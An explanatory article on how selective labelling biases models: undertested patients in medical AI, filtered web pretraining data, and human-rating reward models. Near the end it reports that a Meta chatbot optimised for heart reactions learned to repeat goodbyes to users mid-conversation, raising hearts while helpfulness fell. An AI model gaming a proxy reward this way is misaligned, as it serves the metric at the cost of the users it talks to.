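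A newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, uses a randomised trial in which people make some decisions with AI advice and others without. The trial can measure how much the advice improves or worsens human decisions, but it gives only a range for how well an AI system would do deciding alone. If the system would lend to a group that officers always refuse, and that group makes up 15% of applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might default.

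Outside knowledge can narrow such a range. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the women who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer. These data alone allow an overall rate anywhere from about 1.5%, if none of the untested women had cancer, to about 50%, if all of them did. The rate in published statistics is near 2%, which implies about 1% among the untested women. The researchers built the 2% into their model as a constraint. They also assumed that some recorded features affect who gets tested only by affecting the risk of cancer. In simulations where they knew the right answer, constraints of these two kinds generally made the estimates more accurate. But the overall rate doesn't identify which untested women had cancer, so estimating that still depends on the model's other assumptions.

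### Thyroid lumps that nobody removes

Thyroid nodules are common, mostly harmless lumps in a gland at the front of the neck. Surgery gives the most definitive diagnosis because a pathologist can examine the whole lump, but most people with a nodule never have an operation.

In *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies of nodules that a needle biopsy had failed to classify clearly. They rated 31 at high risk of bias because only patients who had surgery got a definitive diagnosis. In the AI ultrasound studies they chose as representative, 37.9% of the nodules were cancerous, compared with the usual estimate of 20% to 30% for this kind of nodule. The rate is probably even lower among nodules that doctors choose to leave in place. In one study of nodules that a molecular test had rated benign, doctors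 found a single cancer (0.6%) among those they left in place and followed for a median of 34 months.

A model trained on surgically removed nodules may overestimate the risk of the others, and it may also learn the wrong signs. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) lists symptoms, patients' preferences and local practice among the reasons for surgery, along with suspicious test results. A large nodule that presses on the windpipe might be removed even if it looks benign, while a small one that looks the same would be left in place. The benign nodules that were removed would then be unusually large, and a model could learn to treat large size as a sign that a nodule is benign. Neither review reports a model that has done this, but few studies could detect it, since their test patients also come from surgery.

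Better recruitment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and Wang describe a test based on proteins in needle samples that its developers collected prospectively at nine centres. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on 294 nodules, but the analysis included only nodules that were later operated on. ThyNet, an ultrasound system, was trained on images from 8,339 patients with pathologically confirmed nodules and reached an AUC of 0.922, against 0.839 for radiologists. Using a simulation, its developers estimated that it could reduce the share of patients sent for a needle biopsy from 61.9% to 35.2%. But the patients who would benefit most from avoiding a biopsy are the low-risk ones, whom such datasets tend to leave out.

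### When "not tested" becomes "healthy"

Developers who want a model that works for everyone often keep untested patients in the training data and label them healthy. This is common in models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the usual definitions depend on laboratory tests, so a patient without the tests can't count as a case.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies the effects of "disparate censorship", in which doctors also test some groups less often than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are ill. Doctors test 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, and within each group ill and healthy people are equally likely to be tested. The tests find 90 cases in the first group and 30 in the second. Everyone else counts as healthy, so a model learns a risk of 9% for the first group and 3% for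 the second, although the true risk is 10% in both.

Group membership has become a proxy for being tested. Ranking people by group alone gives an AUC of 0.63 against the recorded labels and 0.50 against true disease status. The error can grow once the model is in use. If a hospital tests only people with a predicted risk above 5%, it will stop testing the second group, and the next dataset will show no disease in that group.

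The damage depends on how many ill people go untested, rather than the total number untested. If the 300 people tested in the second group had included all 100 who were ill, every label would have been correct. The error also differs between groups only if the model can tell them apart. If its features include neither group membership nor anything related to it, the model will learn a risk of 6% for everyone, which is too low but equally wrong for both groups.

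Chang and colleagues also simulated less tidy cases. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the model ranked patients less accurately in one group than in the other, and the gap widened as doctors missed more cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, with a difference in AUC of at most 0.01. That group had fewer cases to miss, and missing them exaggerated a real difference in risk, which didn't change the ranking much.

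Gaps also appeared when the disease had different signs in each group but doctors used the same signs to decide whom to test. For example, heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women than in men. If doctors test mainly for the typical male pattern, most of the patients they miss will be women with other symptoms. A model trained on the results could learn to treat those symptoms as harmless.

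Testing rates differ by race in MIMIC-IV, a widely used public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients and found that Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove that doctors undertested them, because the two groups may have had different medical needs. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that purely observational data can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

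Leaving out the untested people would fix the two-group example, because 10% of those tested in each group are ill. In the two-clinic example, leaving them out produced a much larger error than counting them as healthy. The better choice depends on why doctors tested some people and not others, which developers may not know.

### Labelling the rest by a weaker standard

Follow-up or a cheaper test gives everyone a label, but the labels will be less reliable for some people than for others. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries, which tested whether people who can't straighten their arm are likely to have a fracture. All 647 people who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had an X-ray, and 2 of those had a fracture. The researchers followed the other 253 and found that 3 had later elbow problems.

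The 58 were thought to be a random sample of the people who could straighten their arm. If so, about nine of the other 253 (3.5%) should also have had fractures. Follow-up found three, so it probably missed about six. A model trained on the study's labels would learn a fracture risk of 1.6% (5 of 311) for people who could straighten their arm, when the best estimate is about 3.5% (11 of 311).

This correction is uncertain because it rests on two fractures among 58 people, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.4% to 12%. As with the lung scans for blood clots, what counts as an error depends on the target, so missing a small fracture that heals by itself is an error only if the model is meant to find every fracture.

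A weaker standard can also make a test or model look better than it is. Measured against bacterial culture, the genetic test for whooping cough had an apparent sensitivity of 62.5%, but its true sensitivity was 37%. It detected 5 of the 8 infections that culture found and only 5 of the 19 that culture missed. If the two tests had made unrelated errors, the genetic test would have detected about 3 of the 8. Both tests tend to miss mild infections, so using culture as the standard leaves many of the hardest cases out of the calculation.

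A model trained on culture results would also learn from wrong labels, because 19 of the 27 infected patients would be labeled "healthy". If culture missed infections at random, the model would underestimate everyone's risk by the same factor but could still rank patients correctly. If culture mostly missed mild infections, the model would learn to treat signs of mild infection as signs of health. It would then score well when tested against culture because it had learned to make the same mistakes. An automatic verifier that consistently misjudges certain kinds of examples could have a similar effect.

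Sometimes the weaker standard includes information that the model also receives. Li and Wang describe a model that combined ultrasound images with a molecular test to assess 333 patients with uncertain thyroid nodules. Its AUC was 0.831, compared with 0.728 for a baseline that used the molecular test and the needle biopsy. But for some patients who had no surgery, the "benign" label depended partly on the molecular test. This is incorporation bias, and it could lead the model to give the molecular test too much weight.

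### Correcting for who got checked

Statisticians have long tried to work backwards from the people who were checked to everyone who took the test. The best-known method is the formula that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983:

corrected sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative test results, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of checked people in each group who turned out to be ill. The formula assumes that the unchecked people in each group are ill at the same rate as the checked ones.

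*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies such corrections to data on a heart scan that 2,688 people had for suspected coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have an angiogram, the definitive X-ray of the heart's arteries.

| Heart scan | Disease on angiogram | No disease on angiogram | No angiogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
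| Abnormal | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Normal | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among people who had an angiogram, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5% (195 of 200) and its specificity was 14.4% (39 of 271). The formula estimates that 650 of the 1,423 people with abnormal scans were ill, and 144 of the 1,265 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 81.9%, and the corrected specificity is 59.2%.

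A second method, inverse probability weighting, counts each checked person more heavily if people like them were unlikely to be checked. Doctors ordered an angiogram for 30% of people with an abnormal scan, so each person checked in that group counts as 3.3 people. They ordered one for 3.5% of people with a normal scan, so each person checked in that group counts as about 29. When the scan result is the only feature, the two methods give identical answers. Developers can also use these weights to train a model, so that the weighted training data have the same mix of recorded features as the whole population.

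Both methods assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded information, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether they are ill. The formula corrects Cronin and Vickers' example of 500 screened people because only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It would fail at the clinic that tests only patients who look unwell, because weighting, as Li and Wang put it, "does not manufacture missing outcomes", and it can't correct for a reason for testing that nobody recorded.

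The heart data show how much the estimates depend on this assumption. Arifin and Yusof also tried a method that allows the decision to order an angiogram to depend on the disease itself. It estimated a sensitivity of 71.2%, about 11 percentage points lower, and a 30% risk of disease after a normal scan, compared with 11% among the people who had an angiogram. The 30% figure could be right only if the people whom doctors didn't send for an angiogram were ill more often than those they did send. That would be surprising, but ruling it out would require the missing angiogram results.

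### How a correction can fail when its assumption holds

Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the assumption was true by design and the test had a true AUC of 0.750. They selected about 10% of the people for the definitive check, and repeated the selection five times. The checks found between 0 and 4 cases among people whose test result was below the median. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, which would suggest a nearly useless test, to 0.852, which would suggest a good one.

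Over 2,000 repetitions the average was 0.758, close to the truth, so the correction isn't badly biased. But individual results varied widely, and the 95% confidence intervals included the true value only 77% of the time.

Corrected estimates in published studies can also depend heavily on a single case. In one study, 435 women took a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, and 122 of them had the definitive examination. The test's corrected sensitivity was 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In a much larger heart study, the test missed 32 cases among the people checked, and its corrected sensitivity was 65%. Changing the number of missed cases to 25 or 40 would have moved that estimate by only about three points.

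Training a model by weighting is fragile for the same reason. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that doctors often follow sharp rules, testing nearly everyone who has certain symptoms and hardly anyone who doesn't. The few people tested without those symptoms then get enormous weights, and if there are none, that group has no examples to weight. This helps explain why, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard corrections for selection often fail even when the model has all the information the decision-maker had.

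Chang and Wiens propose a method that doesn't divide by these small probabilities. It first trains a model on the tested patients and uses it to estimate the risk of the untested ones. It then retrains the model on all the patients, lowering the estimates for untested patients who resemble the patients doctors usually test, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. In simulations and on a sepsis task built from hospital records, the method reduced differences between groups while ranking patients about as well as other methods. But it can't learn anything about people doctors never test.

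### Checking a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to check some people at random, including those who seem healthy. The clinic that tests only patients who look unwell could also test a random 90 of its other 900 patients. It would expect to find 2 cases, and since each of the 90 represents ten people, 2 cases imply about 20 among the 900. Adding the 40 cases it already found gives 60 in 1,000, the true risk of 6%.

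This works even though nobody recorded who looked unwell. The clinic only has to record which tests were random, because it knows exactly how likely those were. If it trained a model on all 190 tests, 90 random and 100 not, without weighting them, the model would learn a risk of 22%.

A small number of random checks can also be more informative than many checks concentrated on people who already seem ill. In another of Cronin and Vickers' simulations, checking 10% of people (about 500), spread fairly evenly across the range of test results, gave corrected AUCs that mostly fell between 0.677 and 0.820. Checking 60% (about 3,000), with almost no checks among people with the lowest results, gave a wider range of 0.552 to 0.819.

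A random sample still has to be large enough to include some of the missed cases. With 2 cases among 90 people, the clinic's overall risk could reasonably be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Doctors also can't operate on harmless-looking thyroid nodules just to improve a dataset. For such patients, Li and Wang recommend long follow-up, with experts who don't know the model's prediction deciding the final diagnosis. Follow-up is a weaker standard, but a random sample can help there too. In the elbow study, the 58 X-rays showed how many fractures follow-up had probably missed.

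## Which of these biases arise when models are trained on web data?

Unlike a hospital dataset, which comes with diagnoses even if some are missing or wrong, the text that language models learn from has no separate labels. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model sees part of a text and predicts the next word or a word that the developers have blanked out, and the word the writer used serves as the label.

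It is hard to say what counts as a proxy feature, because that depends on what a model's developers want. If a fifth of the web pages that name Australia's capital wrongly give it as Sydney, a model that assigns Sydney a 20% chance after the words "The capital of Australia is" predicts the text as well as possible. Its prediction is a mistake only if its developers want true answers. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, describes a similar mismatch, in which many words may satisfy a user who wants natural text but only one gives the lowest error in training.

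The target therefore has to come from an aim beyond predicting text, such as giving true answers, describing the world as it is or understanding everyone who writes to the model. Correct spelling is a legitimate clue for predicting text, but it becomes a proxy feature if the aim is truth and well-spelled pages happen to be more accurate.

Verification bias hardly arises in pretraining on web data, because every prediction is checked against the missing word, which is always in the text. If the aim is to learn what is true, pretraining has no reference standard, so nobody can apply one unevenly. Referral and spectrum bias can arise, because people and programs decide which texts exist and which ones are used for training.

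### From the writer to the training set

A crawler is a program that finds web pages by following links and saves them. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled pages, and cut it down. They commonly identify each page's language, remove duplicates and then apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects which pages to keep (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). Some also drop any page that contains a word from a blocklist.

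Small differences between groups multiply across these steps. If four steps each pass 80% of one group's pages and 60% of another's, about 41% of the first group's pages will reach the model, compared with 13% of the second's. An advantage of 4 to 3 at each step becomes an advantage of more than 3 to 1 overall.

A filter selects web pages based on their whole text, including the words the model will later have to predict, so selection depends on both the features and the label. This can teach the model a wrong rule, whereas selection that depends only on the features leaves the rule intact. Suppose 1,000 pages contain the same half-sentence, which continues with "isn't" on half of them and "ain't" on the other half. If a filter keeps 40% of the "isn't" pages and 10% of the "ain't" pages, the training data will contain 200 pages with "isn't" and 50 with "ain't". The model will then learn that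 "ain't" has a 20% chance of coming next, although writers use it half the time.

### What people leave out

The first selection happens when people decide what to write, before a crawler collects any pages. People tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what their readers already know, which is called reporting bias. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green. If people mention the colour of 1% of the yellow bananas and 30% of the green ones, the text will contain 9 yellow bananas and 30 green ones. In the odds formula, the true odds of green are 1 to 9, the selection ratio is 30, and the odds in the text are 30 to 9.

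This is the web's counterpart of spectrum bias, because written language leaves out ordinary cases much as the first study of CEA left out milder cancers. A model trained only on these sentences would be right about text, since a writer who mentions a banana's colour probably does have an unusual banana in mind, but it would be wrong about the colour of most bananas. Children's books and encyclopedias can correct this error by stating that bananas are yellow, and so can photographs if the model is also trained on them.

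Captions have similar gaps. Someone who posts a picture of a cow seldom adds that it is standing on grass. CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, may therefore be trained on many pictures of grass captioned with the word "cow", with little to indicate which part of the picture the word describes. As McMilin points out, cows do stand on grass, so the pathway can strengthen this link but not create it.

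Ordinary conversation is also scarce online, and that can distort how a model represents a whole community. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of training text for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. In C4, a large collection made from Common Crawl, about 12% of the documents that a classifier labelled as AAL overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Three native speakers also read a sample, and they thought 51% of the texts in which they recognised features of AAL were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies' social media accounts.

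A model trained on this text could learn to associate the dialect with song lyrics and advertising. It would have had far fewer examples of the dialect's speakers asking questions or describing symptoms.

### Who gets written about

*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) explains how a language model could come to link gender with dates. Someone born in 1801 is about equally likely to be male or female. But someone born in 1801 who has a Wikipedia page is much more likely to be male, because few women of that time had the opportunities that led to lasting fame.

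```
date or place ──→ access to resources ←── gender
                          │
                          ↓
                selected for the dataset
```

Men and women exist in similar numbers in every year and nearly every country. But a person's access to resources depends on gender as well as time and place, and that access affects who gets written about. Access to resources is therefore a collider, so looking only at the people in the dataset makes gender correlate with time and place.

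In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) tested whether models associate gender with dates and countries. The models had to fill the gap in simple sentences that give no clue to gender, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". The years ran from 1801 to 2011. Other sentences named one of the ten countries with the smallest gender gaps or one of the ten with the largest, according to the World Economic Forum. The models were the large versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019).

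Both models gave female pronouns a higher probability as the year increased, with a correlation above 0.75. The results for countries were similar but slightly weaker. To check the explanation, McMilin also put the names of Reddit forums into the sentences. RoBERTa was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT was not, and the link between forum and gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT. This matches the diagram's prediction, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

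The 2024 paper extended the date and place tests to models up to GPT-3.5, including versions trained to follow instructions and versions trained on human ratings. Model size made little difference to the strength of the link, even though the largest model had more than 1,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. The later training stages made the most difference. BART and UL2, two families of models that learn from several kinds of prediction task at once, had weaker links than the others. McMilin suggests that the varied tasks may be the reason, but can't separate their effect from that of other differences, such as the amount of data.

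The link between date and gender also depended on how much the sentence revealed about gender. In one test sentence, a doctor tells a patient that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination. When McMilin changed the date from the earliest to the latest, RoBERTa's probability for a female pronoun moved by 9.3 percentage points. With "the woman" in place of "the patient", it moved by only 0.5. McMilin found the same pattern in a simulation, which generated two unrelated quantities and kept only about 5% of the examples, mostly those where the two had a high sum. This selection made the quantities correlated, but the correlation distorted predictions only when the input didn't contain the real cause of the answer.

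These experiments are good evidence that the models linked gender with dates, but weaker evidence about why. McMilin didn't compare the models with one trained on text free of this selection, and other explanations are possible. For example, older writing often used "he" for people in general, which could produce the same trend even if historians had recorded men and women equally. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models.

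### What a quality filter learns

Some web datasets include only pages that other people have linked to. OpenWebText, an open copy of the data used to train GPT-2, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The most common sources were large British and American news sites.

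Developers then used such collections as models of good writing. To build the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages from random pages in Common Crawl. With this design, which failed on COVID-19 X-rays, the classifier can treat any feature that separates the sources as a sign of quality.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their copy identified the source of new text with 92% accuracy. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

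Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored slightly higher on average. A 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree went with a score only one point higher, as did a doubling of house prices. All the school characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter responds to wealth and education much less than to topic.

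The filter's scores were also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. News articles from reliable and unreliable outlets had nearly the same distribution of scores, with no statistically significant difference, so the filter does little to help a model learn what is true. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the exam question affected the score far more than the examiner's grade did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than essays on the comparison question.

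Some later filters have the same weakness. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained one using OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the example of good text. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary web pages, and the filter learned to treat short texts as good. Changing which OpenOrca texts they used did not remove this preference, which disappeared only when they compared OpenOrca with web pages of similar length, much as matching patients with and without fractures removed the advantage of a hip X-ray model. The GPT-3 filter had favoured longer articles, so what each filter favoured depended on its reference collection.

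Filters of this kind are still useful. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on text that they had filtered more and more strictly, and the models generally got better at answering school science questions. But stricter filtering often made them worse at predicting the reference text itself. The reason lies in what the classifier estimates:

score = p(reference) / [p(reference) + p(web)]

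Here p(reference) and p(web) are the probabilities of a text in the reference collection and in the ordinary crawl. A text can score well because it is unlike typical web pages, even if it is also unlike typical reference texts. The filter therefore works mainly by removing junk, which is common on the web.

We can't tell from that benefit what else the filter removes. Deas and colleagues point out that the standard tests for language models are unlikely to contain any AAL. A filter that removed all AAL from the training data could therefore still raise the scores, just as a model that recognised hospitals did well on new X-rays from the same hospitals.

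### Whose pages disappear

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing is removed by filters. They collected 10.3 million websites that have a page where the owners describe themselves, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site.

The choice of reference text again had a large effect. One filter used Reddit-linked pages as its example of quality. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of pages retained 32% of those from news and media sites, while removing only the lowest-scoring tenth removed 25% of those belonging to estate agents. Rules that don't rely on reference texts also removed some kinds of pages more than others. A set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 47% of pages in one fashion category but 19% of those about law. Fashion pages often consist of product names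 and pictures, so a filter for prose discards what their owners communicate in images.

Language filters had a strong geographical effect. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages associated with East Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed East Asian pages contained names that the filter mistook for another language, and others gave the same text in English and Chinese. Topic explained part of the gap, but Asian pages still had the lowest language scores after the researchers controlled for topic. A model trained on the remaining pages may learn about East Asia more from outsiders than from people who live there.

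The filters didn't always favour the more powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' pages to do better than individuals', since organisations can pay for editors, but most filters scored individuals' pages higher. A country's economic output was also unrelated to the scores its pages received.

Dialect had a more consistent effect on what filters removed. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language (AAL) than the English more associated with White Americans. Their figures for versions of C4 with and without a blocked-word list imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as AAL. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the same list was more likely to remove documents that mention some identities, such as "lesbian" and "gay".

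Blocked-word lists do remove harmful text, and the native speakers found fewer offensive texts in the filtered version of C4. Quality filters are less suited to removing such text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a filter based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that other methods had flagged as harmful. Removing the same share at random would have kept only 55% of the flagged sentences.

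Developers often filter web images by keeping only those that CLIP rates as a good match for their captions. According to Lucy and colleagues, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that this excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced a large image collection filtered this way, warns that the method may worsen CLIP's existing biases. The collection therefore inherits biases that outsiders cannot easily assess, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data.

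### Telling web datasets apart

If each pathway selects for different images, a classifier should be able to tell the resulting datasets apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Twenty human experts scored 45.4% on the same task.

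The result suggested that the datasets contained noticeably different pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The datasets store images at different resolutions, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. Networks could use these traces to identify a dataset even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no recognisable content. When the researchers instead grouped photographs by content, using a model trained to ignore such details, the groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

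They are probably right that resolution explains much of the 84.7%, but their test could easily miss a real difference. If one collection has somewhat more beaches and another somewhat more shoes, a program that groups images by content will separate beaches from shoes, and each group will contain images from every collection. The resolution traces are themselves a mark of the pathway, and a model could use them as a shortcut if they correlated with its target, as networks did with the metal tokens on hospital X-rays.

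Filtered text datasets also contain patterns that identify them. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared datasets that different teams had built from Common Crawl. A small language model could tell C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb apart with 74.8% accuracy, although all three had gone through similar filtering. When it only had to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, it reached about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

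No single feature explained the result. Mansour and Heckel tried to separate the possible causes by removing information from the C4 and FineWeb texts.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87% |
| Text reworded sentence by sentence by another model | 83% |
| Text with line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72% |
| Text reworded freely, with little formatting | 66% |
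| Word counts only | 63% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |

The marks also carried over into the text that models generated. The researchers took three public models, each trained on a different collection, and had them generate text from a single starting word or word fragment. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified which one the model had been trained on for 89.15% of the generated texts, almost as high as its 89.76% accuracy on the original texts.

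A mark does no harm by itself, and recognising a text's source helps a model predict the text. The mark becomes a planted feature when the source correlates with something the developers care about. For instance, if one collection's filter kept mostly textbook-like pages, a model might learn to link that collection's formatting with correct answers, and then give more reliable answers to questions laid out like a textbook. Mansour and Heckel didn't test for effects like this.

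### Does scale remove planted features?

Modern models learn from far more varied data than any hospital's, and some researchers expect this to dilute each source's peculiarities. The arithmetic supports this if the sources differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, selection raised the apparent risk of illness among patients with an irrelevant X-ray mark from 10% to 50%. That risk falls to 14% if only one in ten of the marked patients was selected this way and the rest were sampled at random, but it stays at 50% if all of them were selected this way.

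Mansour and Heckel provide good evidence that variety helps. They trained small models on seven web collections separately and on an equal mixture of all seven, using the same total amount of text each time. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On RefinedWeb, a model trained only on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1, while the model trained on the mixture had 37.4, close to the 35.1 of a model trained on RefinedWeb alone. The mixture-trained model also did better on two outside tests than any model trained on one collection. Since the amount of text was the same, the gain must have come from its variety.

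Saleknia and Sabokrou's results also support this view. If large image collections differ mainly in resolution and hardly in content, then collecting images on a huge scale has already removed much of what made older datasets distinctive. Marty and colleagues' digit experiments suggest that more data can lead a network to stop using a crude shortcut when a better rule is available.

But mixing sources doesn't erase the differences between them. In another experiment, Mansour and Heckel examined a model trained on seven sources in known proportions, including books, computer code and Wikipedia. When they classified the model's generated text by source, they found roughly the same proportions, because the model had learned to imitate each source separately.

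Mixing datasets also can't dilute a preference that they all share. All seven web collections came from Common Crawl and were filtered in some way, so a page that no crawler found is missing from all of them. Counts by Deas and colleagues illustrate how little size alone helps.

| Collection | Documents | Classified as AAL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
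| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has more than 200 times as many documents as OpenWebText but only six times as many classified as African American Language (AAL). Dolma is only slightly larger than FineWeb-Edu but has nearly 200 times as many documents classified as AAL. The classifier made many mistakes, and native speakers found features of AAL in fewer than half of the texts they checked, so the true numbers are probably lower. Still, errors of that size are unlikely to explain the difference between FineWeb-Edu and Dolma.

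The dispute is partly about two kinds of scale, model size and the amount of data. A larger model can make better use of context, which should help when the context determines the answer. When it doesn't, the model relies on how often things occur in its training data, and McMilin's comparison suggests that more parameters do little to change that. More data helps if some of it is collected in a way that favors different text. For AAL, transcripts of ordinary conversation would provide such text. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested rated these transcripts above lyrics and social media posts, so the main obstacle is that few of them are online for a crawler to find.

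## Which arise when models are trained on human ratings?

A pretrained model continues a text much as it might continue on the web, so developers train it further to give answers that people want, usually with example answers first and then with ratings. In the process described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

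Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

A rating records which answer someone chose, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, in which someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A reward model could learn to favour any of these features.

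All three medical problems have counterparts in training on human ratings. Referral corresponds to who gives the ratings, spectrum to which pairs of answers the raters see, and verification to what the raters can check.

### Taste or selection?

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and raters always choose the correct one. Each pair has a long answer from a strong model and a short answer from a weak model. The strong model is right in 800 pairs, so the longer answer wins 80% of the time, although no rater cared about length. A reward model given only the answers' lengths would score the long ones about 1.4 points higher. If length were unrelated to correctness, the longer answer would win half the time.

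Now suppose that both answers are always correct and raters choose the longer one 80% of the time because they like long answers. The reward model would learn the same preference for length, but this time the preference would reflect the raters' taste. If developers want answers that people like, length is then part of the target. If they want correct answers, the raters' taste is a fault in the reference standard, and choosing the pairs more carefully won't remove it.

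Real datasets include comparisons between different models' answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is usually the case in Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a public website where visitors vote between two answers.

### Who presses the button

Many chatbots let users react to a reply, but most users never do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

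This could happen even if people liked farewells no more than other replies. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with either kind, but satisfied users give a heart to one in 600 ordinary replies and one in 300 farewells. Ordinary replies will then get hearts 0.1% of the time and farewells 0.2%. The reward model counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, much as some medical models count untested patients as healthy, so farewells would look twice as good. (The team also raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the training data, but that is selection on the target alone and can't plant a feature.)

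When training gave the heart score a small weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. With a larger weight, it reached 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Hearts rose by 28% in a live test of this version, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. New users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. The reward model also predicted how often ten earlier versions of the chatbot received hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But that test also relied on hearts, so it couldn't show whether they measured satisfaction equally well for every kind of reply.

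*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes similar problems with the thumbs-up button. Users tended to press it after a final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the reward model scored wordy answers above questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, just as X-ray models predicted pneumonia by recognising the hospital. The developers decided not to train directly on these signals. The report does not say how large each bias was.

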